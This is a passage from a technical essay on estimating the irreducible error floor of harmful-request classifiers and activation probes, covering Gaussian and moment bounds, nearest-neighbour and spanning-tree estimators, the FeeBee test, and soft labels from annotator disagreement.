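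Assuming equal covariances when they differ can make the estimate of the floor very inaccurate. *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis* (2025) studies Gaussian classes that have the same mean and differ only in covariance. If an activation has the same mean for both classes but a standard deviation of 1 for benign requests and 3 for harmful ones, Δ is 0 and the formula gives a floor of 50%. Yet a rule that flags values more than about 1.57 from the mean, in either direction, is wrong only 26% of the time.

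### If they are not Gaussian

Real activations may not follow a bell curve. Harmful requests cover subjects as different as malware and self-harm, so their activations could easily form several clusters. In *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments*, Frigyik and Gupta (2011) asked how high the floor can be if we know the classes' means and variances but not their shapes. If we know only the means, the floor can be as high as 50%, however far apart the means are. For a single activation with equal variances and equal class sizes, they showed that the worst-case floor is between 2/(4 + Δ²) and 4/(4 + Δ²).

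| Δ | Floor if Gaussian | Worst case is at least | Worst case is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

The last row is easy to check. Suppose 80% of benign requests have a score of −0.5, 80% of harmful requests have a score of 4.5, and the remaining 20% of each class are ambiguous requests with a score of 2. The class means are 0 and 4 and both variances are 1, so Δ is 4 and the Gaussian formula gives 2.3%. But a classifier can do no better than guess on the ambiguous 20%, so the floor is 10%. This underestimate is worrying for harm detection, where one would expect a cluster of requests with unclear intent.

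The formula can also overestimate the floor. If benign requests score −1 or 1 with equal probability and harmful ones score 0 or 2 with equal probability, the means are one standard deviation apart and the formula gives 31%. The true floor is zero because no score occurs in both classes.

The Gaussian formula can give the wrong floor even in the three-group example. If we number groups A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3 and treat the number as an activation, the class means are 1.14 and 2.82, the average variance is 0.174 and Δ is about 4.0. The formula then gives 2.2%, but the floor is 7%. Swapping the numbers of B and C raises the estimate to 18.8%, although the classifier has the same information and the floor hasn't changed. The Bhattacharyya, Henze–Penrose and entropy bounds don't change when the groups are renumbered, because they depend only on how many requests of each class have each value.

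In practice, Δ also has to be estimated from a sample, and the estimate can be far too large. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) describes a case where this makes the calculated error rate small when the true one is close to 50%.

### Fisher's ratio and the concentric counterexample

Fisher's discriminant ratio is the squared difference between the class means divided by the average variance within the classes. With one activation and equal variances, the ratio is Δ², and Frigyik and Gupta's result caps the floor at 4/(4 + ratio). A high ratio is therefore evidence of a low floor, but a low ratio is not evidence that the floor is high.

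Suppose a representation has two dimensions, with benign requests spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and harmful requests spread evenly around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. Both class means are at the centre, so Fisher's ratio is zero in every direction. But a classifier that uses distance from the centre makes no mistakes, so the floor is zero. The Bhattacharyya and Henze–Penrose bounds are also zero.

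Guan, Loew and Ko (2020), in *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers*, computed several measures on artificial datasets like this one, with 1,000 points in each class. They took most of the measures from a survey by Lorena, Garcia and colleagues (2019), *How Complex is your classification problem?*, which rescales them so that higher values mean a harder problem. The fourth measure below, Guan and colleagues' own, compares distances between points of the same class with distances between points of different classes.

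| Dataset | Fisher's ratio (inverted) | Overlap volume | Nearest-neighbour error | Distance-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.994 |
| Two spirals | 0.947 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.953 |
| Concentric circles | 1.000 | 0.329 | 0.000 | 0.545 |
| Separate blobs | 0.109 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.027 |

Fisher's ratio rates the circles as slightly harder than a random mixture, for which the floor is 50%. Guan and colleagues object to the nearest-neighbour error because it is zero for both the spirals and the blobs, even though the spirals need a much more complicated boundary. Their objection is fair if the aim is to predict how hard a classifier will be to train, but the matching zeros are useful for estimating the floor because neither dataset shows any sign of overlap. Their own measure gives the spirals almost the same score as the random mixture, so it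 would be a poor guide to the floor.

A version of the ratio computed along the direction that best separates the classes handles slanted boundaries better, but it also scores the circles at 1.000. The same problem could arise with real prompts. In the study of intermediate layers by Nikolenko and colleagues, ordinary and sensitive benign prompts fell on opposite sides of the harmful ones. A mixture of the two benign groups could have the same average score as the harmful prompts, and so a Fisher ratio near zero, even if two cut-offs separated benign from harmful prompts well.

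### Other quick measures

The volume of the overlap region uses only the highest and lowest value of each feature in each class, so one unusual request can change it a lot. For each feature, it divides the length of the interval that both classes cover by the length of the interval they span together, then multiplies the results. In the three-group example, with the groups numbered 1 to 3, both classes run from 1 to 3 and the measure takes its maximum value of 1, although the floor is 7%. Lorena and colleagues also warn that the product can become tiny when there are many features. If 100 features each overlap by 90%, the product is about 0.00003.

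A more useful measure is the share of requests whose nearest neighbour, the most similar other request in the sample, has the opposite label. With unlimited data, this share approaches the Henze–Penrose upper bound, which is 9.7% in the example. The lower bound of 5.1% can then be calculated from D, which is 1 minus twice the share. With limited data, neither bound is certain to hold, and the share depends on how one measures similarity. The share can also be too low if the dataset contains several paraphrases of each request, because a request's nearest neighbour will often be a paraphrase with the same label.

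Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two class means and ignores how widely the requests spread around them. Suppose the benign mean is (10, 1), the harmful mean is (10, −1), and requests vary around each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cosine similarity is 0.98, which suggests near-total overlap, but the means are 20 standard deviations apart and the floor is practically zero. Subtracting 10 from the first coordinate of every request changes the similarity to −1 but doesn't change the floor. Means of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, which suggests little overlap, but if the standard deviation is 10, the floor for Gaussian classes is about 47%.

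Two-dimensional maps are probably the most persuasive of these tools and among the least reliable. Many papers use t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that near neighbours in the original data tend to stay close. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any map with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data with arbitrarily weak separation. One of its examples shows two distinct clusters even though all the original points are almost equally far apart. t-SNE can also hide clusters, and *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples where the data have clear clusters but the map doesn't show them. Changing the settings did not fix this, since a map that scored better on t-SNE's own objective could show the clusters less well. A simple projection onto two directions is easier to interpret, but it discards information,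 so classes that overlap on the page may be separate in the full representation.

A measure can also track classifiers' errors closely without bounding the floor. *Spectral Metric for Dataset Complexity Assessment* (Branchaud-Charron, Achkar and Jodoin, 2019) proposes one for images that starts from the product P₀(x)P₁(x) instead of the smaller of P₀(x) and P₁(x). The Bhattacharyya coefficient takes the square root of this product before summing. Without the square root, the sum can be close to zero even when the classes are identical. For example, it is 0.001 if both classes are spread evenly over the same 1,000 values. The finished measure correlates strongly with the test error of neural networks, but that error includes excess error as well as the floor. One network had an error rate of 12% on a dataset with 50,000 training images and 68% on a similar one with 5,000. Much of that gap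 probably comes from the shortage of training data, which doesn't affect the floor.

| Measure | What it needs | Does it bound the floor? | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Both full distributions | Fixes it exactly | An error of 0.02 in the distance moves the floor by a full point |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | Both full distributions, or a formula for their shape | Yes, above and below | The upper bound can be many times the floor |
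| Henze–Penrose divergence | Both full distributions, or labelled examples | Yes, above and below | The midpoint looks like an estimate but has no guarantee |
| Conditional entropy | The posterior for every request | Yes, above and below | Entropy given a decision is not entropy given the representation |
| Gaussian formula | Means and a shared covariance | Fixes it, but only if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances | Ambiguous clusters can make the true floor several times higher |
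| Fisher's ratio | Means and variances | Only from above, and weakly | Near zero for concentric classes that don't overlap |
| Overlap volume | Highest and lowest value of each feature | No | One outlier can raise it, and many features shrink it towards zero |
| Neighbours from the other class | Labelled examples and a measure of similarity | Yes, above and below, but only with unlimited data | Paraphrases make it too low |
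| Cosine similarity of means | The two class means | No | Ignores spread and changes when all the data shift |
| Two-dimensional map | Examples to plot | No | Can invent clusters or hide them |

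## How is the floor estimated from labelled examples?

In the three-group example, we can calculate the floor by counting the benign and harmful requests in each group. We can rarely do this with real requests, because almost every request has a different representation and only one label. From one harmful label, we can't tell whether the posterior at that representation is 1 or 0.6. The simplest estimator avoids this problem by using a classifier's test error as an upper bound on the floor. The others pool the labels of nearby requests, assuming that similar representations have similar posteriors.

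### Testing a classifier

No classifier can beat the floor, so the error rate of any classifier is an upper bound on it. That error rate has to be measured on new requests, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and make no errors on them. A larger test set gives a more precise bound. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model to recognise malicious prompts. On 5,000 test prompts from one dataset, the probe was wrong 4.2% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about 3.7% to 4.8%, so the floor for these activations on that dataset is probably below 4.8%. On another dataset, with only 116 test prompts, the error was 19.8% and the interval runs from about 14% to 28%.

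If a team tries many classifiers and reports the lowest test error, the bound will be too low, because that error is low partly by luck. It is better to choose the classifier on one set of requests and measure its error on another. Even then, chance can push a measured error below the floor. Wheat and colleagues applied the best possible rule to simulated samples of 1,000 cases per class. In 95% of runs, its measured error fell between 1.9 points below the true floor and 1.7 points above it.

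### Nearest neighbours

Any classifier's error gives an upper bound on the floor. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that the error of a very simple one, the nearest-neighbour classifier, also gives a lower bound. This classifier gives each new request the label of the most similar request in a labelled sample. With unlimited data, the two requests have practically the same representation and therefore the same posterior, η. The classifier is wrong when their labels differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η).

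Let m be the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is the lowest possible error at that point. The nearest-neighbour error there is 2m(1 − m). Averaged over all requests, m gives the floor, e, and 2m(1 − m) gives the nearest-neighbour error, R. Since 2m(1 − m) is a curve that bends downwards, its average can't exceed its value at the average m, so R is at most 2e(1 − e). Solving for e gives the lower bound:

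**½ × (1 − √(1 − 2R)) ≤ Bayes error ≤ R**

In the example R is 9.7%, which gives the same range as the Henze–Penrose bounds, 5.1% to 9.7%.

*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) gives a version of the lower bound on error for any number of classes and applies it to a privacy problem, in which an eavesdropper tries to guess which website someone is visiting from patterns in encrypted traffic. The bound limits how well any such attack can do with a given set of features. With unlimited data, it holds for any reasonable measure of similarity.

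Letting several neighbours vote brings the classifier closer to the best rule. With two classes and k neighbours, where k is more than 2, the floor is at least the error divided by 1 + √(1/k). The three-group example shows the effect with unlimited data:

| Neighbours that vote | Error (upper bound) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 99 | 7.1% | 6.4% |

With limited data, the 99th neighbour may be so far away that its posterior is quite different. Even the nearest neighbour can be too far away, which usually makes the nearest-neighbour error too high and raises the calculated lower bound. If a small sample gave an error of 15% in the example, the formula would put the floor above 8.2%, although it is 7%. *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) reports the same problem with other bounds. In simulations with two bell-shaped classes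 in five dimensions, estimated lower bounds often exceeded the true floor when the samples were small.

The floor can also be estimated directly from the share of each request's neighbours that are harmful. If 7 of a request's 10 nearest neighbours are harmful, the estimated posterior is 0.7 and the lowest possible error at that point is 0.3. Averaging these errors over the sample gives the estimate. Counting each request among its own neighbours makes the estimate too low, and leaving it out tends to make it too high. Pierre Devijver's variant measures how often two of the neighbours have different labels. In this example, 21 of the 45 possible pairs do, so the local nearest-neighbour error is about 47%. The average of these local errors over the sample can then be used in the Cover–Hart formula.

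### Counting edges in a tree

The Henze–Penrose divergence, D, can also come from a tree. A minimum spanning tree connects all the requests in a sample, benign and harmful together, using the smallest possible total length of edges. The procedure is short:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of requests.
2. Build the tree. A sample of N requests needs N − 1 edges.
3. Count the edges that join a benign request to a harmful one. Call this number S.
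4. With n requests in each class, estimate D as 1 − S/n. (With b benign and h harmful requests, it is 1 − S(b + h)/(2bh).)

Many edges join the two classes if they overlap heavily, and as few as one does if they are far apart. In the three-group example, we can shift each request slightly at random so that no two share a representation. The tree then has 999 edges, and about 97 of those within the groups join the two classes. This gives a D of 1 − 97/500, or about 0.81, close to the exact value of 0.805.

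*Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* proves a minimum rate at which this estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. The method has no settings to adjust, and it always gives the same answer on the same data unless some distances are tied. One disadvantage is that the tree has to connect distant clusters, so some edges join requests that are far apart.

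### Kernel density estimates

Kernel density estimation estimates the distribution of each class. It places a small bump, usually a bell curve, on every benign request and adds the bumps to get an estimated density for benign requests, then does the same for harmful ones. The two densities and the class sizes give an estimate of η, the probability that a request is harmful, for each request in the sample. The estimated floor is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η over the sample.

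The estimated floor depends heavily on the width of the bumps. If they are very narrow, each request is covered only by its own bump, so its own class looks overwhelmingly likely and the estimate is close to zero. If they are very wide, the two densities look alike and the estimate approaches 50% for classes of equal size. The best width depends on the true distributions, which the method is trying to find.

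### Testing estimators on real data

Researchers usually tested estimators on artificial data with a known floor. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, object that one can almost always find settings that make an estimator work on such data. Their system, FeeBee, tests estimators on real data by changing the floor by a known amount. It replaces a share ν of the labels with random ones. By the label-noise rule given earlier, this moves a two-class floor from e to

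**(1 − ν)e + ν/2**

For real data e is unknown, but it must lie between zero and s, the error of the best known classifier. The new floor must then lie between ν/2 and (1 − ν)s + ν/2. If s is 9%, this range is 10% to 17.2% when ν is 0.2, and it narrows to 40% to 41.8% when ν is 0.8. FeeBee runs an estimator at many noise levels and penalises it whenever its estimate falls outside the range. A perfect estimator scores 0, and random guessing scores about 1.

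Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100) and three text datasets (IMDB, SST2 and YELP). IMDB and SST2 are the most like harm detection because they have two classes, positive and negative film reviews. The table gives each method's best scores on these two datasets after a search over settings and embeddings. It lists the vote among several neighbours twice, once with a separate test set and once with each example classified by all the others.

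| Estimator | IMDB, lower bound | IMDB, upper bound | SST2, lower bound | SST2, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Several neighbours, separate test set | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Several neighbours, leaving one out | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Posterior from neighbours | – | – | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Disagreement among neighbours | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
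| Neighbour error extrapolated to unlimited data | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Spanning tree | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Kernel density | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Renggli and colleagues conclude that the nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree methods give the best lower bounds and are the easiest to tune. No method did best on both the lower and upper bounds. On SST2, however, five other rows in the table have better lower-bound scores than the spanning tree.

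By FeeBee's formula, an estimator that always returned 25%, whatever the data, would score about 0.45 on SST2. Six of the eight upper-bound scores on that dataset are worse. The nearest-neighbour error exceeds the floor even with unlimited data, so part of its penalty is unavoidable. That part is at least 0.27 on SST2, but its actual score was 0.63. The test set has only 872 examples, which may have hurt some of the methods.

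Every estimator needed a transformation of the raw data, such as a pre-trained embedding, to work on real datasets. Renggli and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a linear classifier, and scaled its result by a constant to get a lower bound. On YELP, logistic regression gave a much better upper bound than nearest neighbours but a worse lower bound, even with the best constant.

FeeBee depends on having a good classifier. The best one for YELP had an error of 27.8%, which left such a wide range that one neighbour method scored a perfect 0.00 on the lower bound even though it clearly failed to follow the floor. Even with a better classifier, FeeBee can reject estimators that respond badly to noise, but it can't show where the floor lies between zero and the classifier's error. Suppose the true floor is 7% and the best classifier's error is 9%. An estimator that wrongly reports a floor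 of zero on the original data, but tracks the added noise correctly, never leaves the range and gets a perfect score of 0.

The added noise also falls evenly on all requests. Wheat and colleagues point out that real overlap often occurs at the boundaries between classes, and that estimators may behave differently there. In harm detection, unclear requests are likely to cluster in certain areas.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the same test to balanced error and AUC. They also explain that the test complements the bootstrap because it can detect bias that the bootstrap misses. The bootstrap recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies, so an estimator that is always 5 points too high can still have a very narrow bootstrap interval. With enough label noise, the test's permitted range becomes narrower than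 5 points, and the test detects the bias.

### How many examples are enough?

Wheat and colleagues used simulations in which they could calculate the true floor. They wanted a method for detecting faults in machines, where abnormal readings often form curves instead of simple clusters. They simulated four arrangements: one cluster against another, three clusters interleaved with two, three clusters against a sphere, and a set of nested spheres. For each combination of arrangement, number of features and sample size, they ran about 2,500 simulations, with true floors spread evenly from 1% to 49%. They aimed for a 95% range of errors less than 5 percentage points wide.

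Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall. Meeting the target took at least 1,000 examples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. The last two figures come from the nested spheres, the hardest arrangement. With 2,500 examples per class, the best method met the target with up to ten features for two plain clusters, eight for interleaved clusters, six for clusters against a sphere and four for nested spheres. With nested spheres and 12 features, the estimates ranged from 7.3 points too low to 7.4 points too high.

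A 5-point range is also generous. If the true floor is 7%, estimates of 4.5% and 9.5% are both within it but could lead a team to opposite decisions. The errors might be smaller for low floors, though, since the simulations gave equal weight to floors close to 50%.

The most accurate nearest-neighbour formula changed with the number of features. With few features, it was the nearest-neighbour error itself, which in theory is an upper bound. With more, it was the midpoint between the upper and lower bounds, and with more still, it was often the lower bound. This would be expected if neighbours get further away as features are added, which pushes all the estimates up. A team therefore can't assume that the "lower bound" is below the floor. The spanning tree's upper bound was also too high, by about 2 to 18 points in 95% of runs with interleaved clusters, 20 features and 1,000 examples per class.

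Standard kernel density estimates became much less accurate as features were added. With interleaved clusters and 2,500 examples per class, the typical error (root mean square) was 1.6 points with two features, 8 with four and 28 with ten. Estimating zero every time would have given an error of about 29. This happened because requests with many features are so far apart that each one sits almost alone under its own narrow bump.

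Wheat and colleagues tried to fix this by ignoring each example's own bump and comparing how well the examples fit their own class and the other class. This reduced the typical error with ten features to about 5 points. But with two features, the error grew from 4.6 to 5.7 points as the sample grew from 500 to 2,500 per class, probably because the new formula doesn't converge to the floor. Given the exact distributions in the three-group example, it produces 3.2% instead of 7%.

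### Activations with thousands of dimensions

These simulations used at most 30 features. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a typical harm probe, which reads 4,096 numbers from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's largest source of training data provides roughly 100,000 prompts.

With so many dimensions, even the nearest examples to a request can be far from it. If requests are spread evenly through a cube, a smaller cube containing 1% of them needs sides 10% as long as the full cube's in two dimensions, 63% as long in ten, and 99.9% as long in 4,096. Real activations are probably less extreme, because much of their variation may lie along fewer directions. Wheat and colleagues also designed their data so that every feature helps separate the classes, which may not be true of activations. Their sample sizes therefore don't carry over directly, but they give no reason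 to trust an estimate from a few thousand requests with 4,096 numbers each.

More data doesn't completely solve the problem. If no two requests in a sample have the same representation, the labels are always consistent with a floor of zero, because a sufficiently intricate boundary could separate the classes perfectly. An estimator can rule out a zero floor from such a sample only by assuming that the posterior changes slowly between neighbouring requests. A classifier's test error gives an upper bound without this assumption, but a lower bound requires it unless the sample contains repeated requests with independent labels. Ishida and colleagues avoid using the representation by starting from soft labels.

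The usual remedy is to compress the activations to a few numbers. A team could keep the directions in which the activations vary most, or train a probe and keep only its score. This makes estimation feasible, but the result is the floor of the compressed representation. If the compression merges groups A and B, that floor is 9% instead of 7%, and the nearest-neighbour bounds become 8.6% and 15.7%. The 8.6% lower bound is correct for the compressed representation but exceeds the original 7% floor, so only the upper bound still applies to the full activations.

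A probe also has to be trained on different requests from those used to estimate the floor. With 4,096 numbers per request and fewer than 4,096 requests, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Its scores on those requests would then show no overlap between the classes, whatever the true floor was.

### Copies and shared sources

Paraphrases make the nearest-neighbour error too low. If half of the requests in the example have a paraphrase with the same label in the sample, the error falls by half, to 4.9%. The Cover–Hart range becomes 2.5% to 4.9%, which is below the true floor of 7%.

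Removing every repeated request would also be a mistake. If many users independently send the same request and only some of them mean harm, those repeats are direct evidence of how the classes overlap. The copies to remove are those with a common origin, such as paraphrases that a language model generated from one prompt or repeated attempts by one user.

Fomin's study, which combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, illustrates a related problem with sources. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so the source often revealed the label. A classifier could identify the source from the activations 89% of the time. In ordinary cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC across all the datasets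 fell to 0.912.

Neither figure measures the floor for real traffic. The first describes a collection in which many labels can be inferred from a prompt's source. The second includes mistakes that the probe made because it had never seen that kind of data, and those are excess error. For example, it caught only 43% of the prompts in HarmBench. Every prompt in that set is a harmful request, so the set's floor as a separate population is zero. To estimate the floor for real traffic, a team needs benign and harmful requests from the same stream.

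Small samples can also make harmful and harmless requests look easier to separate than they are. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that probes reached a cross-validated AUC of about 1 with 100 examples per class, at every setting used to limit overfitting. Even if a probe made no errors on 200 new requests, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the 200 requests represent the traffic the classifier will receive.

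### A practical procedure

The following procedure would give a defensible estimate for a set of activations:

1. **Define the population.** Fix the representation and the labelling rule, then draw requests at random from the traffic of interest. If the sample contains equal numbers of benign and harmful requests, the result is the floor for that balance.
2. **Remove copies with a common origin.** Search for near-identical text and near-identical activations, and keep one request from each set of copies. Keep independent repeats.
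3. **Split by group.** Put all requests from one user, conversation or template into the same part of the data. Use one part to train and choose the classifiers and the compression, another as a reference set for finding neighbours and a third for testing.
4. **Get an upper bound.** Train several strong classifiers on the full activations, choose one without looking at the test set, and test it once. With an error near 7%, a test set of about 2,500 independent requests gives an interval of about 1 point on either side.
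5. **Estimate the compressed floor.** Compress the activations to between one and four numbers. For two, three and four numbers, use at least 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500 reference requests per class respectively. Apply the nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree methods, and report how much the results differ.
6. **Check for bias.** Repeat the estimates with a quarter, half and all of the reference data. If they are still falling, they are probably too high. Then randomise some labels in all parts of the data and check that the estimates rise as the FeeBee formula requires. The classifier that sets the permitted range must read the same representation as the estimator.
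7. **Calculate intervals.** Resample whole groups from the test set and keep the reference set fixed. An ordinary bootstrap of the whole sample would create exact copies, and many requests would become their own nearest neighbours.

The report should give the upper bound for the full activations separately from the estimates for the compressed version. If the classifier's error is 9% and the floor for the compressed version appears to be 8%, the team can't conclude that only 1 percentage point of the error is avoidable, because the full activations could have a much lower floor.

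### Has anyone done this for harmful content?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the error floor for any harmful-content representation. Test errors like Fomin's give upper bounds on the floor for particular datasets, but they don't show how much of the error is avoidable.

The closest published work seems to be *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which uses disagreement between annotators to study how well any model could predict emotion labels for text. It concludes that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a set of online comments, is irreducible, but the exact share depends heavily on the estimator. For the best of five models, which had an error of 38.2%, the irreducible share was 39% with one estimator (a floor of about 15%) and 101% with another (a floor of about 38.5%).

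## How is the floor estimated when people disagree about the labels?

If many people label the same request, the share who call it harmful estimates its posterior, with no need to look at similar requests. This share, called a soft label, makes the floor much simpler to calculate.

### Averaging soft labels

Ishida and colleagues propose estimating the Bayes error by using soft labels as η and averaging min(η, 1 − η) over a random sample of requests from the population.

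Suppose that in the three-group example, η is the share of all possible annotators who would call a request in a given group harmful. Each request in group A then contributes 0.022 to the average, each in B 0.417 and each in C 0.023. The average over all 1,000 requests is 0.07.

If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is right on average. A formula proved by Ishida and colleagues puts it within 2.1 points of the floor at least 95% of the time with 1,000 requests, and within 0.7 points with 10,000. The number of activations makes no difference, because the method uses only the soft labels, not the requests themselves. A company could therefore apply it to its moderators' votes without keeping the conversations. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) adapts the average to cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

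The soft-label estimate is the floor for a classifier given the same information as the annotators. If they read only the text, the floor for a model's activations on that text may be higher. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the activations' floor, and a probe's test error is an upper bound, provided that both use the same kind of label. If the classifier also uses information the annotators didn't have, such as account history, its floor could be lower than the estimate.

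The image classifier described earlier had an error below the estimated floor because the error and the floor were based on different kinds of label. When Ishida and colleagues rescored the classifier against labels drawn from the annotators who produced the soft labels, its error was equal to the floor or slightly above it.

A more serious limitation for harm detection is that soft labels measure annotators' opinions about a request, not the sender's intent. If every annotator calls "find vulnerabilities in my code" benign, that request adds nothing to the estimated floor, even if 10% of the people who send it are attackers. The method therefore works better for policies about what a text asks for than for policies about why someone sent it.

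### Why a few annotators give too low a floor

In practice, researchers have to estimate the soft label from the votes of a few annotators. Suppose 40% of all annotators would call a request harmful, so it should contribute 0.4. With one annotator, the share is either 0 or 1, so the request contributes nothing. Three annotators split two to one 72% of the time and otherwise agree, so the average contribution is 0.72 × ⅓, or 0.24. With five annotators, it is 0.30.

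The errors don't cancel, because the estimator takes the smaller of the share and one minus the share, which cuts off overestimates but not underestimates. If the share comes out at 0.2, the request contributes 0.2, but if it comes out at 0.6, the request contributes only 0.4.

| Annotators per request | Group A | Group B | Group C | Estimated floor, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
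| 3 | 0.022 | 0.243 | 0.023 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.302 | 0.023 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.409 | 0.023 | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 0.022 | 0.417 | 0.023 | 7.0% |

Nearly all the bias comes from group B, and Ushio and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. The estimate is never too high on average. With m annotators, a request's average contribution falls short by at most η(1 − η) / (m × |2η − 1|), which is tiny unless η is close to one half. When η is very close to one half, the limit is √(π/(2m)) instead.

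Ushio and colleagues greatly improved on the earlier guarantee by Ishida and colleagues. They regrouped the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, into two. For its 10,000 test images, with about 50 annotators each, the earlier formula allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is uninformative because the floor can't exceed 0.5. The new formula allows only 0.00276, but it requires an upper limit on the floor. Ushio and colleagues used 0.05%, a classifier's error on the original labels. The floor estimated from the annotators' votes is higher than that, so the true guarantee must be weaker. For a harm classifier with an error of 9% and 50 annotators per request, the new formula allows a bias of about 6 percentage points, although the actual bias in the example is only 0.1 points.

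One correction requires knowing whether the probability that an annotator would label each request harmful is above or below one half. Ishida and colleagues show that, with this information, the average share of votes against the more likely label is an unbiased estimate of the floor, even with one annotator per request. But this average is the test error of the best possible rule, and nobody knows what that rule is for borderline requests.

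A more practical option is to split the annotators, so that three vote and a fourth provides the label. The vote sometimes picks the wrong side, so its error rate overestimates the floor on average. In the example, the vote's error rate is 7.9% and the usual average over five annotators is 5.6%. The true floor of 7% lies between the two.

Starting with five annotators and adding 45 more only where the votes are split makes the estimate in the example worse, at about 4.9%. The extra votes reduce the contribution of requests in groups A and C that happened to get a stray vote, but unanimous requests in those groups still contribute nothing.

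### Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often assume it can't. If 60% of annotators call a request harmful, two annotators chosen at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, while a classifier that always calls it harmful agrees with 60% of them. Across the three-group example, two annotators agree 90.3% of the time, and the best classifier agrees with an annotator 93% of the time.

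Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators whose labels depended partly on a single number and partly on chance. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 of these labels had an average F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators on new cases, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The classifier could also outscore the annotators when they had different thresholds, but it scored lower when it had too little of the information they used. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, across six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators.

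The rate at which annotators disagree still limits the floor. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree about a request as often as the labels of a request and its nearest neighbour would differ with unlimited data, so the Cover–Hart bounds also apply to the annotators' disagreement rate. If they disagree on 20% of requests, the floor is between 11% and 20%. Estimating this range takes only two annotators per request, and having so few votes does not bias the disagreement rate.

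### One annotator or the majority

The 7% floor applies if the label comes from one random annotator. If it comes from the majority vote of five, the floor is 4.2%, because the best classifier's error falls from 41.7% to 34.7% in group B and almost to zero in groups A and C. A classifier with a 5% error against majority votes could therefore seem to beat the floor if it were compared with the 7% figure.

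A classifier can score much lower against individual raters' opinions than against their combined labels. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studied a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, each rated for toxicity by 4 to 10 people. One classifier had an AUC of 0.973 against the combined labels, but 0.726 against individual raters' opinions after a correction for inconsistent answers. A predictor that always matched the majority reached only 0.734 against individual opinions.

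A classifier could score higher than that last figure, which Gordon and colleagues describe as the highest score any classifier could achieve. Their predictor gave only yes-or-no answers, and graded scores can reach a higher AUC. In the three-group example, the best yes-or-no rule has an AUC of 0.93, while a score that ranks B between A and C has an AUC of 0.97. Jigsaw also collected more ratings for comments that divided the first raters, so a simple average of its soft labels would underestimate the floor in the way described above.

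The right version of the floor depends on what the classifier is for. A platform that wants to know how many of its users will object to a decision needs the floor for single annotators. A company that enforces one policy needs labels that reflect that policy, and the majority vote of trained reviewers probably does so better than any one reviewer's label.

### Careless labels and real disagreement

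Annotators also misread requests and click the wrong button. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of toxicity labelling, distinguishes such unintended disagreement from disagreement intrinsic to the task. Both raise the floor measured against the recorded labels, but better quality control could remove the unintended kind.

Gordon and colleagues separate stable disagreement from inconsistent answers by checking whether people give the same answer when they rate a comment again. The Jigsaw data include about 100,000 repeat ratings. Where roughly 60% of raters called a comment toxic, people contradicted their own earlier answer 29% of the time. If each answer departs from a person's usual opinion with probability p, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so p is about 18%. For a comment with six votes for "toxic" and four against, Gordon and colleagues estimate that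 54% of the votes reflect a stable opinion that it is toxic and 28% a stable opinion that it isn't. Discarding the other 18% reduces the minority's share of the votes from 40% to 34%, which lowers the floor for that comment.

One check of the method used comments that the same people had rated at least three times, and treated each person's most frequent answer as the truth. The correction moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way to the right value. A person who gives two different answers may be undecided rather than careless, and repeat ratings don't show which.

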